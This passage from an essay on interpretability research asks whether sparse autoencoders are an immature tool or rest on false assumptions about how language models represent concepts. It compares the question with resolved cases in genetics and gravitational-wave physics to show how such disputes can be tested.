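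These gains make it harder to argue that SAEs have reached their limit. But they are gains on internal scores, and even random SAEs do well at sparse probing. Vafaii and colleagues compared BeFOND with other SAEs and a related iterative method. To learn whether users would benefit, somebody could compare BeFOND with the same dense probe on DeepMind's harmful-intent prompts.

### What a claim of immaturity has to contain

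To be credible, a claim that a tool is immature needs a specific fault, a proposed fix, and an estimate of how well the tool will perform once the fault is gone. "SAEs need more work" has none of these. Vafaii and colleagues provide the first two in unusual detail. They identify overlapping features and slow learning of rare ones as faults, explain how each arises, and build a version that addresses both. An estimate of performance on a task outside interpretability would complete the claim. For example, they could predict that a probe on 20 latents will come within 0.01 AUROC of the dense probe on unfamiliar prompts.

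Builders often leave out the estimate because it seems to require guesswork, but they can find a rough ceiling by experiment. They replace the faulty part with a perfect or near-perfect substitute, even an impractical one, and repeat the test. Suppose a tool scores 70 and its baseline scores 85. If the substitute raises the tool's score to 78, repairing that part alone will never beat the baseline. If it raises the score to 92, a repair has to deliver at least 15 of those 22 points, or 68%, to match the baseline.

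AxBench gives a rough upper limit on how well SAEs could steer. Wu and colleagues also tested steering vectors, which are directions built from labelled examples of the concepts and a fair substitute for what a good SAE might find without labels. Prompting beat these vectors too, which suggests that a better dictionary alone will not make SAEs better than prompting at this task. The limit may be somewhat too low, since SAE latents later came close to LoRA, a result that surprised Jørgensen and Hansen because every linear method had done poorly in the original study. Retesting the labelled directions on the same concepts as the SAE, with a separate strength for each direction, would give a better estimate.

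## Test the direction's core assumption directly

SAEs miss features even in artificial data built to fit their core assumption, so researchers have to test that assumption by other means. It helps to split the assumption into claims that could be false separately, since each one, if false, would call for a different response.

| Claim | How it could be false while the others hold | What would still be worth trying |
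|---|---|---|
| Concepts are directions in activation space. | Some concepts form circles or curved surfaces. | Tools that look for groups of directions |
| Only a few are active at once. | Every token involves thousands of weak features. | Probes trained on labels for one concept at a time |
| There is one correct dictionary. | Several dictionaries describe the activations equally well. | Whichever dictionary suits the task |
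| Knowing the dictionary lets people understand the model. | The dictionary is correct but too long, or leaves out how the model uses its entries. | Programs that monitor the latents automatically |

Some uses of an SAE don't require all four claims to be true. Steering towards a concept takes only one good direction, even if other dictionaries would have worked as well. But an auditor who wants to show that a model has no feature for deceiving people needs a complete dictionary and has to understand its entries. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, all four would have only a 41% chance (0.8⁴), so someone can find every claim plausible and still doubt the most ambitious promise.

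### Concepts as directions

Researchers call this claim the linear representation hypothesis, and a lot of evidence supports it. *Capsule Lens* (2026) lists word analogies that work as vector sums, linear representations of space and time, and directions for refusing a request. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the pattern as recurring across diverse model designs.

DeepMind's linear probe detected harmful intent almost perfectly where SAEs fell short, which seems to be further evidence for the hypothesis. If a weighted sum of the activations separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, the information lies along a direction that the SAE failed to isolate, so the result counts against the SAE as a tool.

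However, the probe may have combined several concepts. Suppose a model has separate features for weapons, fraud and malware, each on its own axis and equal to 1 when present. A probe that adds the three and fires above 0.5 detects every harmful prompt, even though the model has no feature for harm. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, or how precisely the next layer can read out a feature. A successful probe is evidence of accessibility, but SAEs also need linear representation.

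Researchers could tell the readings apart by training a probe on some kinds of harm and testing it on others. In the example, a probe trained only on weapons and fraud would detect malware if it had found a direction for harm in general, but would miss it if it had learned only those two kinds. DeepMind's probe did work on prompts from other sources, which supports a shared direction, but only to the extent that those prompts contained new kinds of harm and not just new ways of disguising the same kinds.

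Some concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that can't be reduced to simpler ones. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if some choice of axes splits it into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts, and two breeds of dog might be parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible. On a circle of radius 1, *x*² + *y*² = 1, so *x* limits *y*, and both are nonzero at nearly every point.

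Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find such circles. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each set arranged in order around its own circle. This arrangement suits calendar arithmetic, because adding five days means moving five sevenths of the way around the circle. When they intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found evidence that the models use them for this arithmetic.

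The circles weaken the hypothesis less than the paper's title might suggest. Engels and colleagues point out that a circle still lies in a plane, and they keep the idea that activations are sparse sums of features. They reject only the narrower claim that every feature is one-dimensional.

Even so, the difference matters for SAEs, which have to describe the circle with single directions. Four latents spaced 90° apart can reconstruct every point on it exactly, with at most two active at a time. If the SAE may use only one latent per point, it needs many more. With *n* evenly spaced directions, the worst error is sin(180°/*n*) of the radius, so keeping it below 5% takes 63 latents. The sparsity penalty is nevertheless lower for the larger set. For points spread evenly around the circle, the values of the four latents add up to 4/π on average, or about 1.27, while the single latent's value never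 exceeds 1. An SAE with enough spare latents will therefore tend to cover the circle with many of them, each active on a narrow arc.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found this kind of fragmentation in Llama 3.1 8B. Temperatures, ages, colours and dates formed smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. When they moved the activations gradually from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shapes affect what the model does. They then trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer, and each SAE spread a curve over many more latents than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, and others carried information about the decade.

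Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several of the SAE's known failures. A latent that covers one patch of a curve makes little sense by itself, and amplifying it pushes the activations off the curve, which would make steering unreliable. The account is plausible, but they fitted it to failures that were already known. It also may not apply to harmful intent, which has no natural order as dates and temperatures do. *MAxBench* (2026) reports that the curve-fitting methods it tests currently work only for concepts with ordered values.

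Other recent work also finds shapes more complicated than lines. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) reports that dominant concepts are often roughly linear, but that one-dimensional methods discard the nonlinear geometry around them. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) shows that representations of words shift with context and that no single direction dominates the shifts. So a direction is a good first approximation for many concepts, but some need a different kind of object.

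### Few concepts at a time

SAEs can't confirm that only a few concepts are active at once, because their training forces most latents to zero regardless of what the activations are like. Sparsity would let a layer store far more features than it has neurons, and, according to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, later layers could still read them easily. But a model need not use all of that capacity.

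SAEs of different sizes provide some indirect evidence. If activations were sums of about 40 entries from a fixed list, the reconstruction error should nearly vanish once the dictionary contained the whole list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 latents and roughly 35 to 44 latents active at a time. The first doubling of the dictionary lowered the error by 18% and the last by 6%. The largest SAE still had 42% of the smallest one's error.

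We would expect this if each token involved many more than 40 features, but also if the dictionaries still lacked rare features or the larger ones needed more training, since all eight SAEs were trained on the same 300 million tokens. A better test would keep one large dictionary and vary the number of latents allowed to be active. With a correct dictionary, the error should fall until that number reaches the true number of active features, then level off. A clear bend in a real model would support the claim, but only for an SAE that had already shown the bend at the true number on artificial data.

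### One correct dictionary

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). Researchers usually test uniqueness by retraining the tool and comparing the results.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model. They used the same text in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. An algorithm paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder weights. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the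 figure was 30%. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Retrained SAEs could share few latents even if a correct dictionary exists, because the tool may be unable to find it. The best SAE design recovered only 43% of planted features with realistic frequencies. If two such SAEs both found the common features and filled the rest of their latents arbitrarily, they would share less than half their latents even though the data had one correct dictionary. Consistent with this explanation, Paulo and Belrose found that the latents that fired most often tended to be shared and the rarest did not, though a significant number of unshared latents also fired often. Longer training raised the overlap, which also suggests that the tool is immature. Larger dictionaries lowered it, which is more worrying for anyone who expects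 scale to solve the problem. Someone could test which explanation is right by measuring the overlap between SAEs retrained on planted features.

Some of the unshared latents are interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1, yet the latent paired with it in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that any single training run probably misses some interpretable features. But SAEs with random parts also get good readability scores, so a good description doesn't prove that the model uses the feature.

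High overlap would not have proved much either. Principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data, gives practically the same answer every time, but few people think its components are a model's concepts. Agreement may also come from a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, so they think another group's success in matching latents across layers probably depended on that choice.

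Even SAEs that worked perfectly might learn different latents for the same circle. The four compass latents can be rotated by any angle and still reconstruct the circle exactly, with the same average penalty, so only the plane is fixed, not the four directions within it. Bhalla and colleagues explain the instability of SAEs in this way. If they are right, groups of latents from two SAEs will span the same planes even when the individual latents differ. If the planes differ too, the explanation fails. The explanation would also have to cover latents like the one for Supreme Court citations, which don't obviously belong to any curve.

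To test completeness, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which was now added twice. By a rule based on this experiment, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE had no close match in an SAE half the size. One of them, for the phrase "make sure", had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest counterparts. The smaller SAE was unsurprisingly incomplete, but the larger SAE's other latents mostly split information the smaller one already had into finer pieces.

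A larger dictionary may also combine features that should be separate. Leask and colleagues describe a model that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE could learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. It could also learn nine latents, one for each combination, and use only one. If the colour and shape are perpendicular directions with strength 1, both options reconstruct the blue square perfectly, but the two separate latents add 2α to the loss, while the combined latent has the value √2 and adds only 1.41α. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although six features describe the model better.

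To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues took an SAE with 49,152 latents and trained a second SAE on its dictionary directions. The second SAE rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions that were more general. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

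But these parts explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions. The Einstein latent might be a bundle of general concepts, or it might be a separate concept close to them, whose Einstein-specific part is in the unexplained variance. The second SAE is also under the same sparsity pressure as the first, so its parts may not be atomic either. The result is good evidence that enlarging an SAE will not lead to a canonical dictionary, but weaker evidence that no such dictionary exists, and Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain about that. They recommend trying several SAE sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

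### From a dictionary to understanding

Even a perfect dictionary would help people understand a model only if the model works in a way that people can follow. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) states this assumption as the hypothesis that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. (Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's inner workings, and SAEs are one of its tools.) The paper also says explanations should be causal and falsifiable, so plausible labels for latents are not enough.

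Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a direct test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use only the explanations to predict the activations, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. The explanations have captured what matters about the features if the model works as well as before. If its performance collapses, they have left something out, however sensible they sound. Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures the field can devise, so researchers use weaker ones.

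This result doesn't show whether the tool is immature or the claim is false, because even a perfect explanation of a badly learned latent would fail. To find out how much of the failure is due to the explanations, researchers could run the test on a small model whose features they had built in by hand.

### Rivals that drop an assumption

Another way to test an assumption is to build a tool that doesn't need it. Parameter decomposition breaks up a model's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a later version to a complete four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Lee Sharkey, who worked on parameter decomposition, also co-wrote one of the 2023 papers that brought SAEs to language models.

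The method writes each weight matrix *W* as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each piece responds to one direction in its input, *V*, and adds a multiple of another direction, *U*, to its output. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) lists four requirements. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few pieces as possible. Switching off any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need must also leave the model's output unchanged. To enforce this last requirement, Bushnaq and colleagues search during training for the combinations that change the output most.

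Several pieces can work together, so a concept need not be a single direction. The pieces also stay within the model's original structure, so researchers don't have to guess what structure a replacement should have. They do train a separate network, but only to estimate which pieces each input needs. Bushnaq and colleagues still assume sparsity, meaning that a model doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, because otherwise nobody could divide it into parts.

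The last requirement should also prevent the method from splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies. If ten overlapping pieces could each do the same job, leaving all ten on would make the output up to ten times too large. Bushnaq and colleagues checked this by varying the number of available pieces eightfold, and the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input, the number in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary's size.

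We would expect a stable number if the model had a fixed set of mechanisms, but the pieces could still be the wrong ones. It helps that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in toy models, a kind of control that most SAEs failed. But the pieces in the language model don't fully meet the method's own requirement. After a 20-step search for harmful combinations, the model's predictions moved by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of difference. After 320 steps they moved by 40.2, so some supposedly unneeded pieces still matter a great deal in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much of this robustness a good decomposition needs.

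If parameter decomposition eventually let people understand or edit large models where SAEs could not, it would show that the goal was sound and that SAEs had relied on a mistaken assumption. But researchers would first have to rule out better training as the reason for its success. In Bushnaq and colleagues' comparison, their parameter decomposition method replaced parts of the model with less damage than transcoders did, but it had been trained on the model's final output, while the transcoders had been trained on each layer separately. Once the transcoders were also trained on the final output, the clear advantage disappeared. The new method was still more stable. It did about equally well however the researchers ran the test, whereas transcoders trained for one version of the test often did several times worse on another.

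The method's practical results so far look somewhat similar to those of SAEs. Bushnaq and colleagues changed one piece by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with the letter "o". LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. With only 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects on nearby text but more elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked and the investigation very preliminary. If the method keeps performing worse than simple baselines as it improves, suspicion will shift to what it shares with SAEs, including the assumption that a model consists of sparsely used parts that people can understand.

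### The dispute over the whole direction

Some critics already reject that shared assumption. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that language models are complex systems, with huge numbers of weakly connected parts, and that scientists study such systems from the top down. Meteorologists, for instance, don't follow every molecule in the air. They also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and take this as a sign that the organisation of the parts matters more than the parts themselves.

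The analogy shows that a high-level description can be useful without a complete low-level one, but not that a useful low-level description is impossible. Gao, who defends full understanding as a goal, responds with examples of explanations becoming simpler. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together had over 1,500 channels, and the explanation left out whole layers of another type. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but it did this in models specially trained to be simple. The result shows that a network can do such tasks in an understandable way, not that ordinary models do. Gao acknowledges the difference, but guesses that the techniques will extend to existing models.

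Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could distil the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into about a paragraph. If someone could, they say, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. This is a good argument against a short explanation of everything the model does. But people maintain computer programs that nobody could memorise, and they do it by reading the relevant part when they need it.

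A commenter on Gao's post makes a stronger version of the objection, arguing that to be certain of even one answer about a model, a person must rule out hidden structure anywhere else in it that would make the answer wrong. The commenter had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because models can compensate when researchers disable a part. If approximate arguments are the aim, the commenter doesn't see what makes the programme more ambitious than practical interpretability. Gao admits that the field has no watertight definition of full understanding, so it is hard to say how much of the objection applies to him.

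Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any explanation short enough for people to understand will leave out rare situations, which are often where the risks are. Of their premises, this one best fits the evidence on SAEs. SAEs miss rare planted features, and DeepMind's SAEs lost more of the information about harmful intent on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones. But the argument applies to every simplified account of a model, including those produced by representation engineering, which they recommend and Hendrycks helped to develop. It reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons, and in practice these patterns are often directions in activation space. If concepts had no usable directions, much of representation engineering would fail along with SAEs, though it has the advantage of not needing a complete or unique dictionary.

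Their last premise is that more than a decade of work has produced "roughly nonexistent" returns. Their examples include saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. These maps barely changed when researchers set layers of the network to random values. They also cite a study in which researchers took months to find the parts of DeepMind's Chinchilla model involved in one task, but those parts did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

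These methods rely on different assumptions, so their failures aren't repeated tests of the same claim. Potts replies that interpretability has already improved AI systems, for example when the discovery of a copying mechanism in language models led to better designs for another kind of network. But that is progress in building models, and Hendrycks and Hiscott mainly want progress in making them safe, so both sides could be right.

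Neither side names a result that would change its mind. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that the field's track record should determine how much attention it gets, so practical successes ought to count against their view, but they don't say how many or on what tasks. Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible. He proposes measures of progress, including the test with simulated activations, and treats the present score of zero as room for improvement. But he sets no score or date at which a lack of progress would count against the goal.

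Gao's test could still provide evidence on the disagreement if researchers ran one of its weaker versions separately on common and rare inputs as their methods improved. If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about edge cases, explanations that people can follow will keep failing on rare inputs even as they get better on common ones, leaving a gap that must close before researchers can reach full understanding.

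## Compare with cases whose outcome is known

Nobody knows yet whether SAEs will succeed, so we can't use them to test these checks. We can use older disputes that have ended, provided we judge them only on what people knew at the time. Genetics has two that looked rather alike around 2010 but ended in opposite ways.

### Height and the missing heritability

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests hundreds of thousands of SNPs, places where people's DNA commonly differs by a single letter, for links with a trait. Height was a good trial for the method because it is easy to measure and geneticists attribute about 80% of its variation within a population to inherited differences. Yet by 2010, studies of tens of thousands of people had found only about 50 variants, which together explained about 5% of the variation. *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*, a later review, calls this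 "very discouraging".

One explanation was that common variants don't matter much and that height depends on rare ones, which these studies largely missed. That would make the core assumption behind GWAS false. Another was that common variants matter, but each has too small an effect for these studies to detect. Because a GWAS involves so many tests, researchers accept only very strong associations, usually with a *p*-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, and miss weak ones unless the sample is huge.

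Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, found a way to choose between these explanations without identifying a single new variant. They took 3,925 people who were not close relatives and used 294,831 SNPs to calculate how similar each pair's DNA was. If common variants matter, pairs with slightly more similar DNA should also be slightly closer in height. For two people *j* and *k*, the expected squared difference in height is

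$$E\left[(y_j - y_k)^2\right] = 2\sigma_P^2 - 2\sigma_g^2 A_{jk}$$

Here σ²_P is the total variance in height, σ²_g is the part due to the variants, and *A* is the pair's genetic similarity compared with an average pair. The fitted line had an intercept of 1.98 and a slope of −1.01, so the variants explained 1.01/1.98, or 51%, of the variation. That figure includes a correction for variants that the SNPs track imperfectly. The team's more accurate main method gave 54% with the correction and 45% without it.

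The effect in any one pair is tiny. No pair had a similarity above 0.025, and even that much similarity lowers the expected squared difference only from 1.98 to about 1.955. The method works because 3,925 people form 7.7 million pairs.

Yang and colleagues also ran a positive control. They simulated a trait with a heritability of 80%, caused by 2,000 of the SNPs, and the method estimated 82%. When only rarer SNPs caused the trait, it estimated 59%, so its main weakness was underestimation.

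The 45% implied that GWAS had missed about eight ninths of what common variants explain, and that larger samples would find much of it. Yang and colleagues said so, though they didn't say how many people it would take. The later results were as follows:

| People studied | Variants found | Variation in height explained |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands | About 50 | About 5% |
| Over 180,000 | 180 | Just over 10% |
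| 5.4 million | 12,111 | 40% in people of European ancestry |

The middle row could easily have misled people. According to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, the researchers who found the 180 variants estimated that finding every common variant with a similar effect would raise the total only to about 16%. That estimate left out variants with weaker effects, which turned out to make up most of the total, so someone who took 16% as the method's limit would have wrongly expected it to stall.

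The less variation a variant explains, the more people a study needs to detect it. A variant that explains a share *q* of the variation has about an even chance of passing the usual threshold in a sample of 30/*q* people. The first 50 variants explained about 0.1% each, so detecting them at those odds takes some 30,000 people. The 12,111 variants explain about 0.0033% each on average, which requires 900,000 people.

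The last row comes from *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (2022). The 40% is for people outside the sample used to find the variants, and it is nearly all that common SNPs were expected to explain. The same variants explained only about 10–20% in people of other ancestries, probably because they track the causal variants less well in those groups.

An observer in 2010 would have found a specific fault, a proposed repair and an estimate of the gain in Yang and colleagues' paper, and would rightly have judged GWAS immature. But the evidence was not conclusive. Yang (2011) again got about 45% in 11,586 people. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* got 44.7% in 14,419 African Americans, but also warned that undetected family ties might bias such estimates. The larger GWAS settled the matter by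 finding the variants.

### Candidate genes for depression

Before GWAS became affordable, psychiatric geneticists mostly chose a gene based on their beliefs about an illness's biology, then compared that gene in people with and without the illness. For depression, the favourite was the serotonin transporter gene, which comes in a short and a long version. Many researchers thought the short version made people more likely to become depressed after stressful events.

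*The Genetics of Major Depression* describes the state of the field in 2013. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, and few groups agreed. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, covered 26 of the genes and found a significant effect for seven, compared with the one or two expected by chance. The review also lists five meta-analyses of the serotonin transporter gene, shown here in order of size. An odds ratio of 1 means no link with depression, and 1.20 means that the supposed risk version raises the odds by 20%.

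| People in the meta-analysis | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,014 | 1.20 | 1.00–1.45 |
| 3,051 | 1.08 | 0.96–1.22 |
| 5,363 | 1.05 | 0.96–1.14 |
| 9,459 | 1.11 | 1.04–1.19 |
| 21,739 | 1.09 | 1.02–1.16 |

The effect is smaller in the larger meta-analyses but doesn't disappear, and it is statistically significant in the largest. On these figures alone, an observer in 2013 could reasonably have thought a small effect was real.

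There were warning signs elsewhere. By the review's calculation, a study would need about 9,600 people with depression to have an 80% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 1.09. Yet studies published between 2000 and 2009 on how candidate genes interact with people's circumstances had a median sample of 345 people. In that literature, 96% of new claims were statistically significant, compared with 27% of attempts to replicate earlier ones. The failed attempts also had larger samples than the successful ones. We would expect this pattern if researchers were publishing results that were positive by chance and leaving the others unpublished.

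The decisive test came in 2019, when researchers analysed the 18 genes most studied for depression, using analyses registered beforehand and samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the favoured variants affected depression, either directly or in combination with stress or trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly linked to depression than other genes. Supporters had blamed earlier failures on crude diagnoses and on ignoring people's circumstances, but the results were the same across several definitions of depression and several kinds of adversity.

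GWAS of depression had also been disappointing. As late as 2015, *Gene–Environment Interaction in Major Depression* reported that they had not clearly identified any variants either. The two methods' successes gave little reason to prefer one over the other, but their predictions differed. Candidate-gene researchers expected effects large enough to detect in a few hundred people, and samples of that size had already given contradictory results. If depression resembled height genetically, a GWAS would need far more people than anyone had yet studied.

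That is what happened in depression genetics. The strongest association in a later genome-wide association study (GWAS) of more than 480,000 people had an odds ratio of only 1.044. By a rough calculation, a study needs about 170,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an association that weak at the usual GWAS threshold. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* (2026) reports that researchers have now linked dozens to hundreds of places in the genome to depression, and describes a large, reliable interaction with any single common variant as possible but unlikely. So the goal was sound, but researchers were wrong to assume that a few genes with sizeable effects would explain the illness.

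### The test of growing power

The general test is to make the tool more powerful and see whether the effect approaches the size its supporters predicted or shrinks towards zero. Suppose they predict an effect of size δ, and a study gives an estimate *b* with standard error *s*. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the study multiplies the odds in favour of the predicted effect, as against no effect, by

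$$\exp\left(\frac{\delta\,(b - \delta/2)}{s^2}\right)$$

The evidence favours whichever of δ and zero is closer to the estimate, and it gets stronger as *s* gets smaller. For example, suppose the predicted effect is 10 and the estimate is 4. In a small study with a standard error of 10, this estimate multiplies the odds by 0.90, which hardly changes them. In a study with 25 times as many people, the standard error is 2, and the same estimate multiplies the odds by 0.08.

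A supporter may answer that the true effect is 4. It might be, but that is a new prediction and should go through the same test with a larger sample. In the table for the serotonin gene, the largest meta-analysis gives an odds ratio of 1.09, which is about halfway between no effect and 1.20 on a logarithmic scale. If 1.20 was the prediction, the 2013 figures could not settle the question without a bigger study.

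Some shrinkage is normal even when an effect is real. A small study can usually reach statistical significance only if luck has inflated its estimate, so the first published effects tend to be too large. An effect that keeps shrinking each time the sample grows should worry supporters.

Statistical significance is a poor guide in very large samples, because even a slight bias becomes significant with enough people. The height researchers had a better check, predicting the height of people outside the original sample. For a tool like the SAE, the equivalent check is whether its performance on a downstream task gets closer to the baseline over several versions.

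### LIGO and the silence that was expected

LIGO is a set of American detectors built to find gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. The most promising sources were pairs of neutron stars or black holes that spiral inwards and merge. The team published several reports titled *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*. The 2009 report covered six months of data, and the 2011 report covered the 2009 and 2010 runs, which also used the European detector Virgo. Neither report found a real signal.

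This did not surprise the physicists. In 2002, shortly before the searches began, Cutler and Thorne, in *An Overview of Gravitational-Wave Sources*, had written that the initial detectors would be lucky to observe about one merger a year, while an upgraded version would probably observe tens to thousands. In 2010, the LIGO and Virgo teams published more careful estimates in *Predictions for the Rates of Compact Binary Coalescences* (2010). They multiplied the rate of mergers per galaxy, *R*, by the number of galaxies within reach:

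$$\dot{N} = R \times \frac{4}{3}\pi \left(\frac{D}{2.26}\right)^3 \times 0.0116$$

*D* is the greatest distance, in megaparsecs (about 3.3 million light years each), at which a detector can pick up a merger in the best position. Dividing by 2.26 allows for mergers in worse positions, and 0.0116 is the number of galaxies like ours per cubic megaparsec. For neutron stars, the initial detectors had a *D* of 33, which puts about 150 galaxies within reach. At the likely rate of 100 mergers per galaxy every million years, they would detect about 0.015 a year. The advanced detectors were to have a *D* of 445, which gives about 370,000 galaxies and 37 detections a year. The published figures are rounded:

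| Merging pair | Initial detectors, per year | Advanced detectors, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutron stars | 0.02 (0.0002–0.2) | 40 (0.4–400) |
| Neutron star and black hole | 0.004 (0.00007–0.1) | 10 (0.2–300) |
| Two black holes | 0.007 (0.0002–0.5) | 20 (0.4–1,000) |

If detections occur at random at an average rate of *Ṅ* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is $e^{-\dot{N}T}$. The likely rates for the initial detectors add up to 0.031 a year, so the chance of finding nothing in two years was 94%. Someone who gave the project a 50% chance of being sound should have lowered it only to about 48% after two years without a detection.

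For the advanced detectors, the likely detection rates add up to 70 a year, so a year at full sensitivity without a detection would have been practically impossible. The lowest published rates add up to 1 a year, which leaves a 37% chance of no detections after one year and 5% after three. Even at those rates, three years without a detection should have lowered the same person's confidence to about 5%. The upgraded LIGO made its first detection, of two merging black holes, in 2015.

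It mattered that the physicists had ruled out other explanations when the early searches detected nothing. According to *Gravitational wave astronomy* (2016), the initial detectors slightly exceeded the sensitivity their designers had predicted in the 1990s, so nobody could attribute the lack of detections to a faulty instrument. During the runs of 2009 and 2010, some members of the team moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave, and the search found the fake signal. This was a positive control on the whole process, from the mirrors to the data analysis.

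The researchers also calculated which merger rates the lack of detections ruled out. The upper limit in the 2009 report for neutron-star mergers was over 200 times the likely rate and about seven times the highest rate astronomers thought possible, so the search had not yet tested any serious theory.

The physicists were worse at predicting dates. Cutler and Thorne thought it very likely that detectors would observe mergers within seven years, and in December 2009 *Compact Binary Coalescences in the Band of Ground-based Gravitational-Wave Detectors* still predicted the first detections in "only a few years". A critic counting calendar years would have called Cutler and Thorne's forecast wrong by 2010, but they had expected the upgrade to begin in about 2007, and it came later. A threshold should therefore specify how much observation the tool has done and at what sensitivity, so that a delay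 in building the tool doesn't count as evidence about the world.

### What SAE researchers can't calculate

Geneticists and physicists could work out what a better instrument should find because they had evidence from other sources. Geneticists knew from family resemblance that height is strongly inherited. Astronomers had used only three pairs of neutron stars observed in our own galaxy to estimate how often such pairs merge. The estimate could have been wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction, but it was good enough to predict different results for the two generations of detectors.

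To make a similar forecast for SAEs, researchers would need to know how many features a model has, how often each is active, and how well an SAE of a given size finds features of a given frequency. Experiments with planted features can help with the last of these. There is no good independent estimate of the number of features in a real model, and Templeton and colleagues said they had none for Claude 3 Sonnet. A forecast that the next SAE will perform within some margin of a linear probe is therefore mostly a guess. It is still worth making, but if it fails, supporters can say the guess was too optimistic and keep the core assumption. If LIGO's forecast had failed, its supporters would have had a harder time, because they would have had to explain away the evidence from neutron stars.

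In their height study, Yang and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in height all common variants explain together, without identifying the variants individually. Researchers could similarly estimate how well a perfect sparse dictionary would do at a task, which would set an upper limit on what better SAEs could achieve. AxBench's labelled directions provided a rough limit of this kind for steering.

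### Famous cases are chosen for their endings

Supporters of a disappointing tool often cite neural networks. In the late 1950s, Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned from examples, and the press expected much of it. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of trainable connections can't learn to do some simple tasks, such as detecting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Many researchers lost interest. Neural networks came to dominate image recognition only after 2012, when people could train networks with many layers on far more data and much faster computers.

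An observer in 1970 could have said that the proven fault belonged to one version of neural networks and that more layers might remove it. But nobody had a good way to train the extra layers or could calculate how much data and computing power they would need. Calling neural networks immature would have been a defensible guess, but the observer could not have said when they would work or what threshold they had to reach first. In this respect, SAEs are more like neural networks in 1970 than like LIGO in 2010.

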